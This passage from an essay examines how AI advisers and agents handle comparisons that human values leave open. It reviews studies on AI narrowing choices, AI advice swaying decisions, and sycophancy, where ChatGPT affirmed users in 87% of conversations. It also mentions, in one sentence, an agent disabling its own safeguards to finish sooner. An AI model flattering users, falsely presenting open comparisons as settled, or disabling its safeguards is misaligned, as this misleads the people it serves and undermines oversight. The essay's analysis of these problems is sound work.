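Each person's own choices might still become narrower. In the first study in *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between two Facebook pages that a person already followed, up to 50 times for each of 1,000 people. The researchers compared its picks with random picks from the same pairs. A generic agent, given no information about the person, favoured popular pages, which made people's selections less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations. An agent given a profile of the person reduced distinctiveness by only 0.08 standard deviations, but it reduced the variety of topics in each person's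 selection by 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts for themselves. The generic agent's picks were far less distinctive than theirs, by 2.2 standard deviations, though somewhat more varied. The personalised agent's picks were more distinctive than people's own, but drew on a slightly narrower range of psychological profiles. Following two pages doesn't show that someone finds them hard to compare, so neither study isolates hard comparisons. Both show what can happen when one agent repeatedly chooses among things a person likes. A personal weight may preserve the differences between people while reducing the variety in what each person gets.

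### Does AI advice move people who are torn?

Those agents made the choices themselves, whereas an adviser can make people more alike only if they follow its advice. In a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found that 75% of those who had a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice. GPT-4o may have advised some of them to do what they already intended.

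Experiments on moral dilemmas avoid that problem by controlling the advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged dilemmas after seeing the verdict of either a human majority or an AI. An AI that gave reasons swayed them about as much as the majority did. The reasons may not be necessary, however. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used the dilemma of whether to push one man off a bridge to save several others, and ChatGPT's verdict influenced people even after the researchers deleted its argument. Bad arguments seem to be worse than none, since *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

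*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in real-money donations between people who first talked to ChatGPT, to another participant or to nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People were offered a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. They rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. What people had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave, so many of them may not have been torn.

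ChatGPT's own answers in that study complicate the worry about a single weight, because they show that a model can have a sharp answer of its own and still adapt its advice to the person asking. When the researchers asked it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it advised people and named a figure, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

The largest of these experiments on advice and choice found that chatting with an AI brought people with opposing leanings closer together, even though the AI mostly offered arguments for what they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to save or to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision.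 People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and about 0.81 apart after one. The gap narrowed about as much in subjective tasks as in those with a correct answer. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts, and they converged more when the AI stated more facts and raised more opposing arguments. This differs from a system that sends everyone to A. People who change their minds because they have learned something have no reason to want their old views back.

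An AI can also shift people's values without recommending anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers in real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend an action or promote any value. The rest read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Those who had talked to a model then prioritized personal interests over social ones more than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift had largely disappeared by the next dilemma, and people's advice did not become detectably more alike.

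A brief shift matters most to someone who is torn. If a conversation moves the woman from a weight of 0.48 to 0.52 for an afternoon, she accepts job A instead of job B, and she still has that job after the effect wears off. None of these experiments used the small-improvement test to identify people facing a hard comparison, so they provide only indirect evidence about such people.

### Advice that names a winner

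If an assistant tells the woman that A is clearly better and she takes it, she gets a job that is not determinately worse than B, but the false report can still harm her when she relies on it again. If A's employer later cuts the job's security from 4 to 3.2, a system with a weight of 0.55 still ranks A above B, by 5.84 to 5.80. Thinking A is the clear winner, she has little reason to bargain, though she could threaten to leave if she knew that B was just as reasonable. She may also think that a friend with the same values who took B made a mistake.

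Talking to an AI can make people more confident even where there is no correct answer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's subjective tasks, participants who had chatted with an AI were more confident that they had made the decision that was best for them. Some of that confidence may be deserved, because they had thought about more considerations, but not if it came from being told that an open comparison was settled.

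An assistant that agrees with everyone doesn't push all users toward the same choice, but it still misrepresents indeterminate values. Maier and colleagues found that ChatGPT affirmed what people were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Such an assistant might tell one user that job A is better and another user with the same values that job B is. About as many people would take each job as before, but if those values don't rank the jobs, both users have been told something false.

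The best defence of plain recommendations is that people don't take them literally. A friend who says "go to Lisbon" is suggesting a holiday, not reporting a fact about value, and listing the merits of Barcelona would be tiresome. This defence seems right for holidays, but it is less convincing when an assistant gives a page of reasons why a career suits someone. In that case the assistant can add one sentence, such as "I would lean towards A, but B would be just as reasonable." It has to add this only when it is true, because saying it when one option is better would also be misleading.

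### The case for leaving sharp orderings alone

Software ranked options long before machine learning. A route planner puts the fastest road first, and a shopping site sorts by price. Wang points out that people have been content to let such programs choose for them, and that it would be a double standard to object to AI merely because, like them, it can't recognise hard comparisons. Wang still thinks the problem is more pressing for AI, which does more general work with less supervision. Users also know that a route planner's first suggestion is the quickest road and may not be the nicest, but when an AI tells them "A is the better job for you", it sounds like a judgement about everything that matters.

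Self-driving cars have no time to consult anyone, and Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military uses. When a system can't consult anyone, identifying a comparison as hard doesn't help it choose. A fixed weight at least makes its choices consistent.

The most important argument for sharp systems is that the worst things an AI could do don't involve hard comparisons. In another of Wang's examples, a car can arrive a little earlier by taking a 50% risk of killing a pedestrian. This is unacceptable under every acceptable set of weights, so a system that uses any one of them will wait. The same goes for an agent that could finish a task sooner by stealing or disabling its own safeguards. Keeping the indeterminacy therefore adds little protection against catastrophe. Chang told Cherwell that on the present course "we are definitely going to get AI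 misalignment", which is plausible only if misalignment includes settling comparisons that human values leave open.

The argument assumes that the weight is acceptable and stays so. Suppose the woman comes to care more about security, and her range moves to 0.32–0.52. A- is better than B only at weights above 0.525, so B is now determinately better, but a system with a weight of 0.55 still chooses A-. If the system had consulted her about hard comparisons, it would probably have detected the change, because she would have chosen security more and more often. Without consulting her, it can't detect the change unless its designers check her weights in some other way.

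### What each kind of system needs

How much of this matters depends on what the system does and for whom.

| System | Faithful in choice | Faithful in report | Faithful in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | in what it recommends | essential | enough to tell hard from easy |
| Delegate | essential | when the user asks | for important choices |
| Allocator | essential, in its rule | to the people affected | in the design documents |
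| Long-running agent | essential, over whole series | essential | essential |

An adviser, such as a chatbot that discusses job offers, leaves the decision to the user, so what it says matters most. It shouldn't recommend an option that is determinately worse than another, and when the stakes are high it should say whether the comparison is hard. It doesn't need an explicit set of weights if it can accurately predict which comparisons the user's values leave open.

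A *delegate* acts for one person, for example by booking a hotel, choosing a film or driving a car. It must at least be faithful in choice, and during a drive that may be all anyone can ask. A delegate that also handles job applications or medical appointments has to mark hard comparisons internally so that it can hand the important ones back to the person. For films and books, it could vary its picks among equally acceptable options, which would counter the narrowing that Matz and colleagues measured. It shouldn't vary its picks when the effects of its trade-offs accumulate, because changing the weights from one choice to the next wastes time or money.

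An *allocator* divides livers, school places or interviews among many people. It should treat similar people similarly, and no one person's commitment can settle who comes first, so a sharp rule is appropriate once someone with authority has chosen it. The public documents behind the rule should record what was open before that choice, so that people who lose out can find it.

A long-running autonomous agent might manage someone's work, money and correspondence for years. It needs all three kinds of faithfulness because it makes long series of choices that nobody checks one by one, while the person's values keep changing. A fixed fallback weight keeps it from making wasteful reversals. It also has to accept "neither is better" as an answer, which, as Benavoli and colleagues showed, keeps a rational person from looking error-prone. And it has to remember which comparisons the fallback settled.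 Otherwise, after a year of accepting interesting projects because its fallback weight was 0.55, it would have a long record that seemed to prove the person preferred them.
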